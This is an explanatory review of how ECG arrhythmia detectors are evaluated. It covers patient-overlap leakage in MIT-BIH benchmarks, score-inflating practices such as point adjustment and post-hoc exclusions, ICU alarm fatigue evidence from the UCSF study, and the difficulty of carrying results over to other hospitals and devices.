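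The remedy is a patient-disjoint split, in which no patient appears in both the training and the test set. Philip de Chazal and colleagues proposed the best-known one for the MIT-BIH recordings in 2004. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025), de Chazal's team left out the four recordings with paced beats and divided the other 44 into two sets of 22, called DS1 and DS2. They first separated odd-numbered recordings from even-numbered ones, then swapped some to give the two sets a similar mix of beat classes. Researchers train the model on DS1 only and test it on DS2.

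AAMI's standard specifies how to score a detector but not how to divide patients between training and testing, so a paper can follow it and still use a random split. DS1 and DS2 also have a small flaw, because the man who supplied recordings 201 and 202 appears in both. Ayyub and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same set.

### The same model tested both ways

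The clearest evidence comes from studies that trained one type of model under both kinds of split. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepArrhythmia* with a convolutional neural network, a design that detects local patterns in its input. Silva and colleagues report similar pairs of results from two earlier papers.

| Model | Measure | Patients shared | Patients separate |
|---|---|---|---|
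| Network tested by Li and colleagues | Sensitivity for S beats | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| | Sensitivity for F beats | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Convolutional network in Silva and colleagues' review | Accuracy | 99.48% | 88.34% |
| | PPV | 98.83% | 48.25% |
| Spiking network in the same review | Accuracy | 98.26% | 92.07% |

Accuracy falls by 6 to 11 percentage points, but sensitivity for the rare classes falls far more. DS2 has 388 F beats, so a sensitivity of 0.5% means that the network found about two of them. The 88.34% accuracy is close to what a program would get by calling every beat in DS2 normal, although that network's sensitivity of 90.9% shows that it was more useful than such a program.

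Models memorising patients explains only part of the gap. Nagarajan and Polachan count 373 fusion beats in recording 208, which is in DS1, and 362 in recording 213, which is in DS2. Together these make up more than nine-tenths of the fusion beats in the database. A model trained on DS1 therefore learns what a fusion beat looks like almost entirely from one person and is then tested mostly on fusion beats from another. Their shape varies a great deal between people because a fusion beat blends the patient's own normal and ventricular beats. With a random split, the model trains on examples from both patients.

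The S beats have a similar problem. Recording 232 is in DS2 and supplies about three-quarters of the 1,833 S beats that Li and colleagues count there. (They put some escape beats in class N, so their total is lower than Mommen and colleagues' total.) A model that fails on this patient can detect at most about 25% of the S beats. Ayyub and colleagues' test set has only 920 S beats, fewer than recording 232 contains, so this patient must be in their training set. Both splits separate patients, but they test S-beat detection quite differently. A better approach is to repeat the test with several patient-disjoint splits, so that each patient is in the test set at some point, and report how much the results vary.

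A random split on these recordings gives a score that is too high for new patients, while the DS1 and DS2 split may give one that is too low for a detector trained on more people. The 2019 network learned from more than 53,000 patients and would have seen far more variety than DS1 offers. A low DS2 score therefore reflects the small training set as much as the design of the model. A random split is still unacceptable, even with more data.

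Normal beats also still dominate the data when patients are separated. Li and colleagues' main system, which combines a language model with ECG measuring tools, scored about 95% on DS2 when all beats were pooled, but it labelled 64% of the S beats and 91% of the F beats as normal.

### How often patients overlap

Silva and colleagues examined 122 papers on ECG classification published between 2017 and 2024. They chose 100 largely for their citations and the other 22 because they dealt with low-power hardware. Only 37 (30%) kept patients separate between training and test data. The sample shows what the most influential papers did, but it is not representative of the whole field. Ayyub and colleagues cite an earlier review, *Deep Learning-Based ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2023), as also finding that tests with shared patients were more common.

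The 30% figure is probably a little low. Silva and colleagues' table lists the 2019 network as failing to separate patients, although Hannun and colleagues tested it on people who were not in the training set. This error alone barely changes the total, but it suggests that other entries could be wrong too.

Two papers from June 2026 continue the practice. Tran and colleagues' paper uses a random split, and Nagarajan and Polachan's takes training and test data from the same 44 recordings. Nagarajan and Polachan trained their autoencoder on up to 200 normal pieces from each recording, and the test probably included most of those pieces. Because the autoencoder had already learned these patients' normal beats, it would probably produce more false positives on new patients. Its PPV of 55% may therefore overstate its performance on them.

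Other groups are more careful. Mommen and colleagues used DS1 and DS2, which keep training and test patients separate, because earlier ECG work with their type of network had mixed them. A January version of their study, *Inter-patient ECG Arrhythmia Classification with LGNs and LUTNs*, compared methods under both kinds of split. Reporting both lets readers compare the result with older papers and see how much of the score depends on testing a model on the same patients it was trained on.

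### When a detector may learn its patient

Defenders of overlap reasonably reply that, in practice, a detector can often adapt to its patient. Someone who wears a patch for two weeks produces plenty of data for this, and a cardiologist would also want to see a patient's earlier ECGs before judging a new one. AAMI allows for some adaptation by leaving the first five minutes of each recording out of the score. Silva and colleagues describe a wearable detector that trains on ECGs from many people and then on five minutes from the patient. They support this kind of adaptation and recommend more work on devices that keep learning while in use.

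Calibrating a detector to each patient justifies using the same patients in training and testing if the test matches clinical use. The calibration beats must come before the test beats, and there should be no more of them than a clinic would have. If the detector needs labelled beats, someone must be available to label them. The score must exclude the calibration segment.

A random 70/30 split does not meet these conditions. It gives the model the equivalent of 21 labelled minutes from each half-hour recording, scattered from beginning to end. Many of the training beats come after the test beats, so in real use nobody could have labelled them yet. The training data also includes examples of nearly every abnormality the patient will have, whereas the first five minutes may contain none.

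Calibration is more realistic in some settings than in others. A technician could label the first five minutes of a two-week patch recording with little effort. A watch owner has nobody to label the recording, so the watch would have to adapt without labels, for example by learning the owner's usual beat shape. In intensive care, a patient may arrive already in an abnormal rhythm, and a monitor that treats the first few minutes as normal could learn to ignore that rhythm instead of flagging it.

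A developer who relies on calibration should therefore report scores both with and without it. The score without calibration shows how the detector performs when a new patient is first connected.

### Leaving out difficult recordings

Removing recordings that the detector handles badly also raises its score. Some exclusions are reasonable. Researchers who follow AAMI's rules all drop the same four recordings, which contain paced beats, and they decide to do so before seeing any results. The manufacturer can then state that the detector is not meant for people with pacemakers, and a clinic can act on that.

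Nagarajan and Polachan kept the paced recordings but left out four others, with a different reason for each:

- In recording 108, the QRS complexes are upside down.
- In recording 114, the first signal comes from a different lead than in the other recordings.
- In recording 117, the labels mark a point slightly after the R peak.
- Recording 203 has a lot of high-frequency noise.

Leaving out recording 117 is easy to defend because the problem is in its labels. The other three recordings contain conditions that a wearable device will encounter, such as unusual electrode positions and noise. Recording 203 also contains 444 ventricular beats, so excluding it removes noisy data in which a detector would have had real abnormalities to find.

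The researchers made a second round of exclusions after the test, which raised the detector's PPV to 75%. They identified the recordings that produced the most false flags and removed seven of them, citing unusual beat shapes, a drifting baseline or distortion. They also removed normal beats next to ventricular ones, along with markers that do not represent heartbeats. The detector stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.4% and its F1 from 66.6% to 79.2%. The seven recordings account for 10,958 false flags, which appears to be nearly half of the total, based on the published percentages.

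The second result is a poor estimate of performance because the detector's own errors determined which patients were left out, though Nagarajan and Polachan describe it as fairer and more representative. The paper gives both sets of figures, but its abstract mentions the filtering and gives only the higher F1.

It is fairer to let the detector skip poor signal, and to report how much of the recording it skipped and how many true events fell in those stretches. The skipped time then counts against the detector. This does not settle how far people agree on which signal is unreadable.

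### Choosing the threshold on the test data

A researcher who tries many alarm thresholds on the test set and reports the best result has tuned the detector using the test labels, so part of the reported performance is luck.

Choosing a detector's threshold on the test data inflates its reported accuracy more when the test contains less independent data. Suppose a detector assigns random scores to 10 events and 10 non-events. Its accuracy on new data would be 50%, but if the researcher picks the threshold that works best on those 20 cases, the reported accuracy will average about 62%. With 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, the average is only about 51%.

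This matters even for the MIT-BIH recordings. Their test set, DS2, has almost 50,000 beats, but these come from only 22 recordings, so for choosing a threshold its effective size is closer to 22 than to 50,000. A threshold that suits a few patients with many abnormal beats can noticeably improve the overall score and still work badly for other people.

The usual safeguard is to keep a third group of patients for such decisions. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of their training patients, chose a threshold on that group and fixed it before running the test. This threshold controls when the system takes extra measurements. Moving it across the range they examined changed the pooled F1 by at most 1.4 percentage points, so they would have gained little by choosing it on the test set. A threshold for sounding an alarm is likely to matter more, because moving it directly trades missed events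 against false alarms.

The same concern applies to any decision a researcher makes after seeing the results. Nagarajan and Polachan calculated their threshold from training beats, which is good practice. But when the compressed version of their model did badly in evaluation, they removed 887 unusual pieces of normal ECG from the training data and retrained it.

They also chose the scoring rule partly by its results. Their detector classifies the stretch of signal between two beats, so each labelled beat has a stretch on either side. They had tried three ways to match stretches to beats in earlier work, and kept one that "performed better". This rule counts an abnormal beat as found if the detector flags either stretch, but a normal beat as correct only if the detector flags neither. The rule is sensible for a device that should miss few abnormal beats, but the score is a fair estimate only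 if the rule was chosen for that reason before the test.

A whole field can make this mistake even when every researcher is careful. Of the 122 papers that Silva and colleagues examined, 96 used the MIT-BIH recordings. Researchers read each other's results, copy the designs that scored well and are more likely to publish an improvement than a failure. After two decades of this, the best designs probably suit the patients in DS2 somewhat better than they suit patients in general. The difference is hard to estimate without testing the designs on recordings that nobody has used before.

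### Point adjustment

Some anomaly detectors judge each sample of the signal rather than whole beats. Researchers often apply point adjustment before scoring them. If the detector flags at least one sample in an abnormal stretch, point adjustment counts every sample in that stretch as correctly flagged. It leaves the detector's output outside abnormal stretches unchanged.

The practice became popular through work on monitoring web services, notably a 2018 paper by Xu, Chen and colleagues. They reasoned that an engineer needs only one alert about a fault, so the software need not flag every moment of it. Similarly, a nurse needs only one alert about an episode of VT. But when a fault or episode is long, a detector has many chances to flag part of it by accident.

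Suppose a program ignores the ECG and flags 5% of samples at random. Its chance of hitting an abnormal stretch of 100 samples at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

so point adjustment credits it with detecting 99.4% of such stretches. Now take a signal with 10,000 samples, including ten abnormal stretches of 100 samples each. The expected results are as follows.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
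|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 994 |
| False negatives | 950 | 6 |
| False positives | 450 | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 5% | 99.4% |
| PPV | 10% | 68.8% |
| F1 | 6.7% | 81.3% |

The program achieves an F1 of 81% without using the signal. The adjustment inflates both PPV and sensitivity, because a flag that is correct by chance counts as 100 true positives, while a false flag counts as only one false positive. In practice, the program would raise about 500 brief alarms, and only one in ten would be right.

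Longer episodes make the problem worse. The MIT-BIH recordings have 360 samples a second, so 100 samples last less than a third of a second, while ten seconds of VT would cover 3,600. A program that flagged one sample in 1,000 at random would flag at least one sample in that episode 97% of the time.

Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that, after point adjustment, random scores could match or beat published detectors on standard benchmarks. They proposed adjusting a stretch only if the detector has flagged more than a chosen percentage of it. With a 20% threshold, the random program in the example would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting credit for a given stretch. But a high threshold can penalise a detector that raises one correct, brief alarm, so the choice should depend on how the device will be used.

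Huet, Navarro and Rossi took another approach in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022). They measure how close in time the flags are to the true events, then compare the result with what random flags would achieve. A near miss therefore lowers the score less than a flag in the wrong part of the recording.

AAMI's episode sensitivity is just as easy to satisfy, because any overlap with an episode counts as a detection. But AAMI also asks for duration sensitivity, on which the random program would score only about 5%. For a bedside monitor, testers should also report the delay before the first correct alarm, because point adjustment gives full credit even if that alarm comes in the last second of an episode.

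## The view that alarms and workload are the real test

Many nursing and patient-monitoring researchers think that even a fair accuracy score measures the wrong thing. When a bedside monitor sounds an alarm, a nurse still has to hear it, believe it, go to the patient and decide what to do. These researchers consider a detector reliable only if staff can act on its alarms, which depends partly on how many other alarms those staff are dealing with.

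In *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, Hu (2019) calls for future monitors to be precise, to predict a crisis before it happens, and to let clinicians trace the data behind each alarm. A precise alarm is both very likely to be true and actionable, meaning that a clinician can act on it. An alarm for a real but harmless arrhythmia is not actionable, although an accuracy test would count it as a true positive.

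A false alarm in intensive care interrupts someone immediately, unlike a false flag in a patch report, and a slow response to a true alarm can be fatal. In *Catching Cardiac Danger Earlier and More Accurately*, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) nursing school explains that surviving sustained VT often depends on a defibrillator shock within three minutes.

### The UCSF alarm study

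Much of the evidence for this view goes back to Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every monitor alarm in UCSF's five adult intensive care units (77 beds) throughout March 2013. They also stored the signals behind each alarm, including seven ECG leads, blood pressures and the pulse wave from the oxygen sensor. The ethics committee waived consent because the recording did not affect anyone's care, so the study could include all 461 patients.

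The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 48,173 hours of monitoring. About 1.15 million were for arrhythmias, 0.61 million for vital signs outside their limits, and 0.79 million for technical problems such as a detached electrode. Most appeared only as text on the screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms of six audible arrhythmia types. One of their main checks was arterial pressure, which is measured continuously in some intensive care patients through a thin tube in an artery. It shows whether the heart is pumping even when the ECG electrodes fail. The nurses accepted an asystole (stopped heart) alarm as true if the pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the medical record described a cardiac arrest. They rejected it if the pressure did not fall, any of the seven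 ECG leads showed a QRS complex, or a clear pulse wave from the oxygen sensor matched the patient's usual rhythm.

An arterial pressure signal was available for only 28% of the alarms, but the nurses could judge 94% from the seven ECG leads alone. When two nurses judged the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | Trigger | Alarms | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
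| Asystole | No QRS complex for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 531 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | Coarse waves without QRS complexes | 158 | 107 | 51 | 32.3% |
| VT | Six or more ventricular beats in a row, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 502 | 3,352 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more ventricular beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 224 | 4,135 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No QRS complex for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 1,963 | 87.7% |
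| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more ventricular beats in a row, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 40 | 1,219 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 1,405 | 11,251 | 88.8% |

(The nurses could not classify the remaining 15 alarms.)

One patient set off 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

The 88.8% figure applies only to the six types, which made up about 3% of the alarms that sounded. Nobody judged the rest. A detector that removed every false alarm of these types would have cut the number of audible alarms per bed per day from 187 to about 181. Most of the audible alarms came from other sources, such as limits on heart rate, blood pressure and breathing.

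Drew and colleagues also did not look for arrhythmias that failed to trigger an alarm, so their study cannot measure the monitors' sensitivity. They do report that several alarms preceded each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests that month, which is reassuring only about the most serious events.

### What set off the false alarms

The patient with 5,725 alarms had left bundle branch block and very small QRS complexes in the six limb leads. The monitor missed beats and reported pauses and asystole, although the chest lead showed the beats clearly. Among the false alarms that the team checked, QRS complexes were visible in at least one lead in 91% of the asystole alarms and 94% of the pause alarms. According to Drew and colleagues, monitors should ignore waves smaller than 0.15 millivolts under the US standard, to avoid mistaking P waves for beats. Manufacturers often choose a higher cut-off,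 such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the beat to reach it in more than one lead.

Bundle branch block and pacemakers also widen the QRS complex, which makes ordinary beats look ventricular. The monitors had a mode for pacemaker patients, but staff had switched it on for only a third of them.

Movement caused some of the most convincing false alarms. In 8 of the 51 false ventricular fibrillation alarms, a single clean lead showed that the rhythm was not fibrillation, while artefact in the other leads looked like it. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, often not including the clean one, so a nurse could easily have believed the alarm. But the signal was poor in only about 9% of false alarms, which surprised the researchers, so better electrodes would prevent fewer false alarms than one might expect.

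Alarm settings caused many more alarms. One patient had persistent AF and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, while the alarm limit stayed at the hospital's default of 130. Over a six-day stay, the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for AF, an average of about 211 an hour. Most of them were probably correct, but they gave the nurses no new information.

### Correct alarms that need no response

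Of the 502 true VT alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device quickly ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 (7%) lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommended treatment.

This does not mean a monitor should wait 30 seconds before sounding an alarm, because all 12 long episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders. Drew and colleagues suggest letting hospitals set the delay at ten seconds, which would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms and left 25 for staff to document or treat.

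Accelerated ventricular rhythm is a clearer case, because guidelines recommend no treatment for it. UCSF researchers later examined 223 true alarms of this type and found that none was actionable or associated with harm, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Alarm fatigue* (2019). Staff had acknowledged only one of the alarms in a patient's record, and *AVR Alarms May Need to Be Silenced*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, adds that no related treatment followed within 15 minutes. The lack of response could also mean that staff had stopped listening, but it is consistent with the guidelines. UCSF has since replaced the audible alarm with a silent message, a change it expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

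A correct alarm can also count as a success in an accuracy test even if the patient doesn't get the treatment they need. *Datawarehouse-enabled quality control of atrial fibrillation detection in the stroke unit setting* (2023) describes 109 stroke patients whose monitors had raised AF alarms. In four of them, the monitor had correctly detected AF but the doctors missed the diagnosis, and none of the four went home on blood thinners to prevent another stroke.

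### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Written in terms of prevalence, the share of cases in which the event is present, the formula for PPV is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a detector has 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and examines 10,000 recordings.

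| Prevalence | Recordings with the event | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 80 | 96% |
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.8 | 99.9 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row. A company that tests it on a collection of ECGs with many arrhythmias can truthfully report a PPV of 96%, while a hospital that uses it on ordinary patients may find that nine in ten flags are wrong.

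Continuous monitoring makes this worse because the detector runs so often. A monitor that classifies the ECG every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day. At 99.9% specificity, it produces about nine false positives per patient per day, or more than 170 a day in a 20-bed unit.

The UCSF monitors did better than that, with a specificity for VT of about 99.98%, even though 87% of their VT alarms were false. Their 48,173 hours of monitoring contain about 17.3 million ten-second segments, and the 3,352 false VT alarms would fill 0.02% of them if each took up one segment. Sustained VT that needed treatment occurred 12 times, or once in 167 days of monitoring. To raise no more than 12 false alarms over the same period, a detector could wrongly flag only about one segment in 1.4 million.

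Detectors that judge single beats have the same problem. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) describes a wearable detector that would raise about 4,700 false flags a day for a typical patient. The paper estimates that requiring five abnormal beats in a row would cut this by about 90%, which would still leave hundreds a day.

Prevalence in this calculation is the share of decisions in which the event is present, which can be much lower than the share of patients with the disease. In the stroke unit study, 75% of the patients had an AF diagnosis by discharge, but only 60% of the AF alarms were correct. AF often comes and goes, so a monitor can raise a false alarm while a patient with the disease is in normal rhythm.

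Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome is much rarer. People with it are born with an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles, which can cause fast rhythms and occasionally sudden death. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, built a detector from two public collections in which 142 of 66,951 recordings had a WPW label. On held-out recordings from these collections, the detector found 8 of 14 WPW recordings and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 6,699, for a specificity of 99.96% and a PPV of 73%.

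Altman then ran the detector on 10,344 recordings from a third collection. Nine reached its two highest levels of suspicion, and all nine were false positives. Specificity had barely changed, at 99.91%, but only two recordings in this collection had a WPW label. Even if the detector had also flagged both, its PPV would have been 18%. The test provides considerable evidence about false flags but almost none about sensitivity, because it included so few true cases. Altman interprets it the same way.

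A detector with a low PPV can still be useful. Altman cites a Chinese screening programme that used AI to filter 3.57 million single-lead recordings before cardiologists looked at them. Although about 17 of every 18 flags were wrong, the filter cut the number of recordings the cardiologists had to read for each confirmed WPW case from about 1,104 to about 18. A bedside monitor doesn't filter recordings that a nurse would otherwise have to read, so each false alarm adds to the nurse's work.

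### More recent figures

Later alarm counts are similar in scale to UCSF's. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (2024) reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four units, including 11 to 16 of the most urgent kind. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. The two busier hospitals had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical, so a better arrhythmia detector would not have prevented them.

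Estimates of how many alarms are false vary more. The UCSF nursing school still puts the figure as high as 90%. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, gives a range of 72% to 99% for older studies and up to 94% for newer ones, though its figures include true alarms that were unimportant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. These results can all be right. A heart rate of 131 against a limit of 130 sets off a valid alarm that needs no response, and studies that cover every kind of alarm include many of these. A percentage is hard to interpret unless the study specifies which alarms it judged and whether "false" includes "not worth acting on".

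A higher PPV can also come with more alarms. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring system* (2025) compared a new patch system with standard monitoring. Eight of the standard system's 20 high-priority alarms were false, compared with one of the patch system's 365. However, of the patch system's 364 correct high-priority alarms, 361 were for a very fast rhythm from the heart's normal pacemaker and only three were for VT. The patch system also raised 1,879 lower-priority alarms, of which 194 were false, while the standard system raised 581, of which 182 were false. Overall, a larger share of the patch system's alarms was correct, but it raised nearly four times as many. Whether nurses would be better off depends on how many of the extra alarms needed a response.

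UCSF researchers are now comparing current bedside monitors, an improved version of their signal-processing program, and a new AI model on the same recordings. The data include 4,500 patients from 2024 and 2025, half of them outside intensive care. Funding runs through 2028.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many unimportant alarms gradually stop reacting to them, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Its signs include responding late, turning the volume down and switching alarms off, according to *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* (2026).

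In 2010, the press reported the death of a patient at a well-known US hospital. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, as Drew and colleagues recount. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarms in 2013 and made alarm safety a national goal for 2014.

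The questionnaire paper cites 566 alarm-related deaths in FDA and Joint Commission records, and *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* gives more than 650. Such reports show that alarm failures kill people, but they are weak evidence of how many deaths false alarms cause, partly because hospitals do not report every case. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) also lists broken equipment, poor training and too few staff among the reasons for alarm-related errors, and an incident report may not separate these from alarm fatigue.

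The Swedish emergency departments provide a more direct measurement. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most urgent alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the next level. Each added second of response time was associated with 128 extra alarms an hour for the most urgent level and about five for the next. Nurses seem to have kept responding quickly to the most urgent alarms and let the others wait. But busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms, so the alarms may not have caused the delay. The times also show only how quickly staff confirmed an alarm, not how quickly they treated the patient.

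False alarms can harm patients even when staff respond to them. Harvey (2023) warns in *A new algorithm for an old problem* that doctors who mistake movement artefact for ventricular tachycardia may unnecessarily give heart drugs, thread a catheter into the heart or implant a device.

Outside hospital, the patient may have to deal with the alarm alone. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2024) followed patients wearing a device that can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. At least one false alarm occurred in 58% of them, and those patients averaged 6.1 a month. Across all patients, the average was about 3.5 false alarms a month, compared with 0.28 appropriate ones.

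### The manufacturers' reply

The usual defence of today's monitors is that they are meant to miss as little as possible. A missed cardiac arrest can kill someone within minutes, while a false alarm briefly interrupts a nurse. Even Hu, who is very critical of current monitors, calls missing a critical alarm "unacceptable". The UCSF results also suggest that the approach works as intended, since alarms preceded every arrest.

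Critics answer that an alarm nobody responds to is no better than a missed event. In a made-up example, one monitor detects 99% of dangerous episodes, but staff respond in time to only 80% of its alarms, so 79% of episodes get a timely response. Another monitor detects 95%, and staff trust it enough to respond in time to 95% of its alarms, so 90% of episodes get a timely response. The less sensitive monitor is safer here, but only because of the assumed response rates. The deaths and delays described above do not show how much faster staff respond when more alarms are true, so researchers would have to measure that.

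Manufacturers also argue that hospitals cause much of the alarm load through their settings. Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015), in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements*, made this case for GE Healthcare, which supplied UCSF's monitors. They ran the UCSF recordings through GE's 2012 program and compared it with the 2003 version the hospital had been using. They found that the newer program raised 66% fewer false alarms with no loss of true ones.

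That comparison left out 24 patients who had produced 81.3% of the false alarms. Kaski and colleagues attributed those alarms to settings in the 20 patients with pacemakers and to the patient's condition in the four with bundle branch block. If the newer program did not reduce their false alarms, total false alarms would drop by only about 12%. The improvement among the remaining patients also fell to 18% when the older program ran in its high-sensitivity mode for ten patients with small QRS complexes.

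The 24 patients almost certainly include the one who set off 45% of the alarms, because 81.3% would be very hard to reach otherwise. GE's team blames such alarms on the patient's condition, while Drew and colleagues blame the program for ignoring a lead in which the beats were clear. Drew and colleagues have the better argument, because a manufacturer can change which leads the program reads, while nobody at the bedside can change a patient's bundle branch block.

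GE has a stronger argument about the hospital's defaults. Its factory settings showed pauses and accelerated ventricular rhythm as silent text, but UCSF had changed both to audible warnings, and these two types account for 54% of the false alarms in the study. In other cases, UCSF had made the monitors quieter. The factory settings used the loudest alarm for a run of only three to five ventricular beats, and the hospital had reduced it to a single beep.

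Nurses' alarm settings cannot account for all false alarms. Pelter and colleagues note that nurses cannot adjust alarms for asystole, ventricular fibrillation or VT, and those three types produced 35% of the false alarms in the 2014 study.

The settings that nurses can change are often hard to find. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to complete 40 common tasks on a Philips monitor in a simulated case. Only half could troubleshoot a false ECG alarm, 16 could turn off the alarms for AF and irregular rhythm, and 19 could switch off the pacemaker mode. Only two of the 40 tasks were completed by all 30 nurses. The nurses were volunteers from one hospital, and most had no recent training on the monitor. But they used the same model at work, so their difficulties suggest that the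 monitor's design is partly responsible for poor settings.

### Setting a limit on alarms

If workload is the real test, developers need to measure it. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) uses the number of alarms per bed per day and the number needed to evaluate, which is 1 / PPV, or how many alarms staff must check to find one true event. For the six UCSF alarm types together, the number needed to evaluate was about nine. Staff had to check roughly 300 VT alarms to find one that needed treatment, counting only VT that lasted at least 30 seconds and excluding the patient whose implanted device ended each episode.

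*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that developers agree an alert budget with staff before they train a model. Its example is a 20-bed unit that will accept at most two alerts a day, of which at least one in three must be actionable. The paper concerns software that compares clinical notes with vital signs, but the same method would work for an ECG detector. At the UCSF rate, a 20-bed unit would have about 33 false VT alarms a day, which alone would exceed that budget many times over.

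An alarm budget is not enough by itself, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. The cardiac arrest study therefore compares how many cases its model and older warning scores detect at the same number of alarms, and how many alarms they raise at the same sensitivity.

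## Whether scores hold in other hospitals, devices and patients

A hospital can use published results to set an alarm budget only if the detector performs on the hospital's patients as it did in the test. The DS1 and DS2 split keeps training and test patients separate, but that isn't enough to show this, because both halves of the MIT-BIH data come from one hospital and one labelling team. An external test uses recordings from hospitals, devices or populations not used in development. Detectors usually do worse on these recordings, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to a complete loss of useful output.

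### What changes between hospitals

Devices may record from different leads. An adhesive patch records from a position that matches none of the twelve standard leads, so a detector that expects named leads has to be given the patch signal under the wrong name. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested the same patch recordings under every possible lead name. One detector's average AUROC ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 82%, depending only on the lead name.

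Sampling rates also differ between datasets. The MIT-BIH recordings have 360 samples a second, while INCART, a set of recordings from St Petersburg, has 257. A detector that assumes 360 samples a second would measure a 140 ms ventricular beat in INCART as 100 ms, which is a normal width. Converting every recording to one rate prevents this error. Cornely and Mirsky, in *Impact of Pre-Processing Decisions on Automated ECG Classification Accuracy*, found that all of the top 15 teams in a 2021 competition did so, compared with six of the bottom ten.

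Li and colleagues also tested their MIT-BIH-trained system on other databases. Its F1 score remained high, at 0.93, on a database of supraventricular arrhythmias, but fell to about 0.55 on INCART and on VitalDB, which contains recordings from surgical patients. Two simpler models showed the same pattern, so the researchers attribute the drop to differences in the data, including sampling rates and leads, rather than to their system's design.

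Filters can also mislead a detector by giving it a clue unrelated to the heart. A commentary from the European Society of Cardiology examines a model that sorted ECG printouts into four groups, including current and past heart attacks, with up to 99.29% accuracy. One batch of printouts came from equipment that kept frequencies up to 100 hertz, while earlier batches stopped at 25, so the model may have learned to recognise the equipment.

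The mix of diseases also varies between sources. In the data assembled for *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024), 38% of recordings from one Chinese source show sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise normal rhythm, compared with under 1% from another.

Some of this variation comes from differences in labelling. In *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, Reyna, Sadr and colleagues list 7,615 recordings of atrial flutter from a hospital in Ningbo and none of atrial fibrillation (AF). A large European database has 1,514 recordings of AF and 73 of flutter. AF is much more common than flutter, so both rhythms were probably labelled as flutter in the Ningbo data. A detector that correctly reported AF in those recordings would be scored as wrong.

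### Ventricular beats outside MIT-BIH

In *Beyond MIT-BIH*, Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues tested one detector on the standard benchmark and then on much larger collections. They started with xECG, a foundation model (a network that first learns general features from a very large, often unlabelled collection of ECGs). They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled beats from MIT-BIH and INCART, keeping training and test patients separate.

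On MIT-BIH, the detector's F1 was 0.973 for ventricular beats but averaged 0.599 over the AAMI classes, so it was already weak on other kinds of beat. The researchers then tested it on a simpler task, detecting whether a recording contained any ventricular beats. On 6,871 recordings from CPSC 2018, a Chinese competition dataset, sensitivity was 93.0% but PPV was 50.1%, so about half of the flagged recordings had none. On 706,073 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a US hospital collection, sensitivity was 82.6% and PPV was 64.8%.

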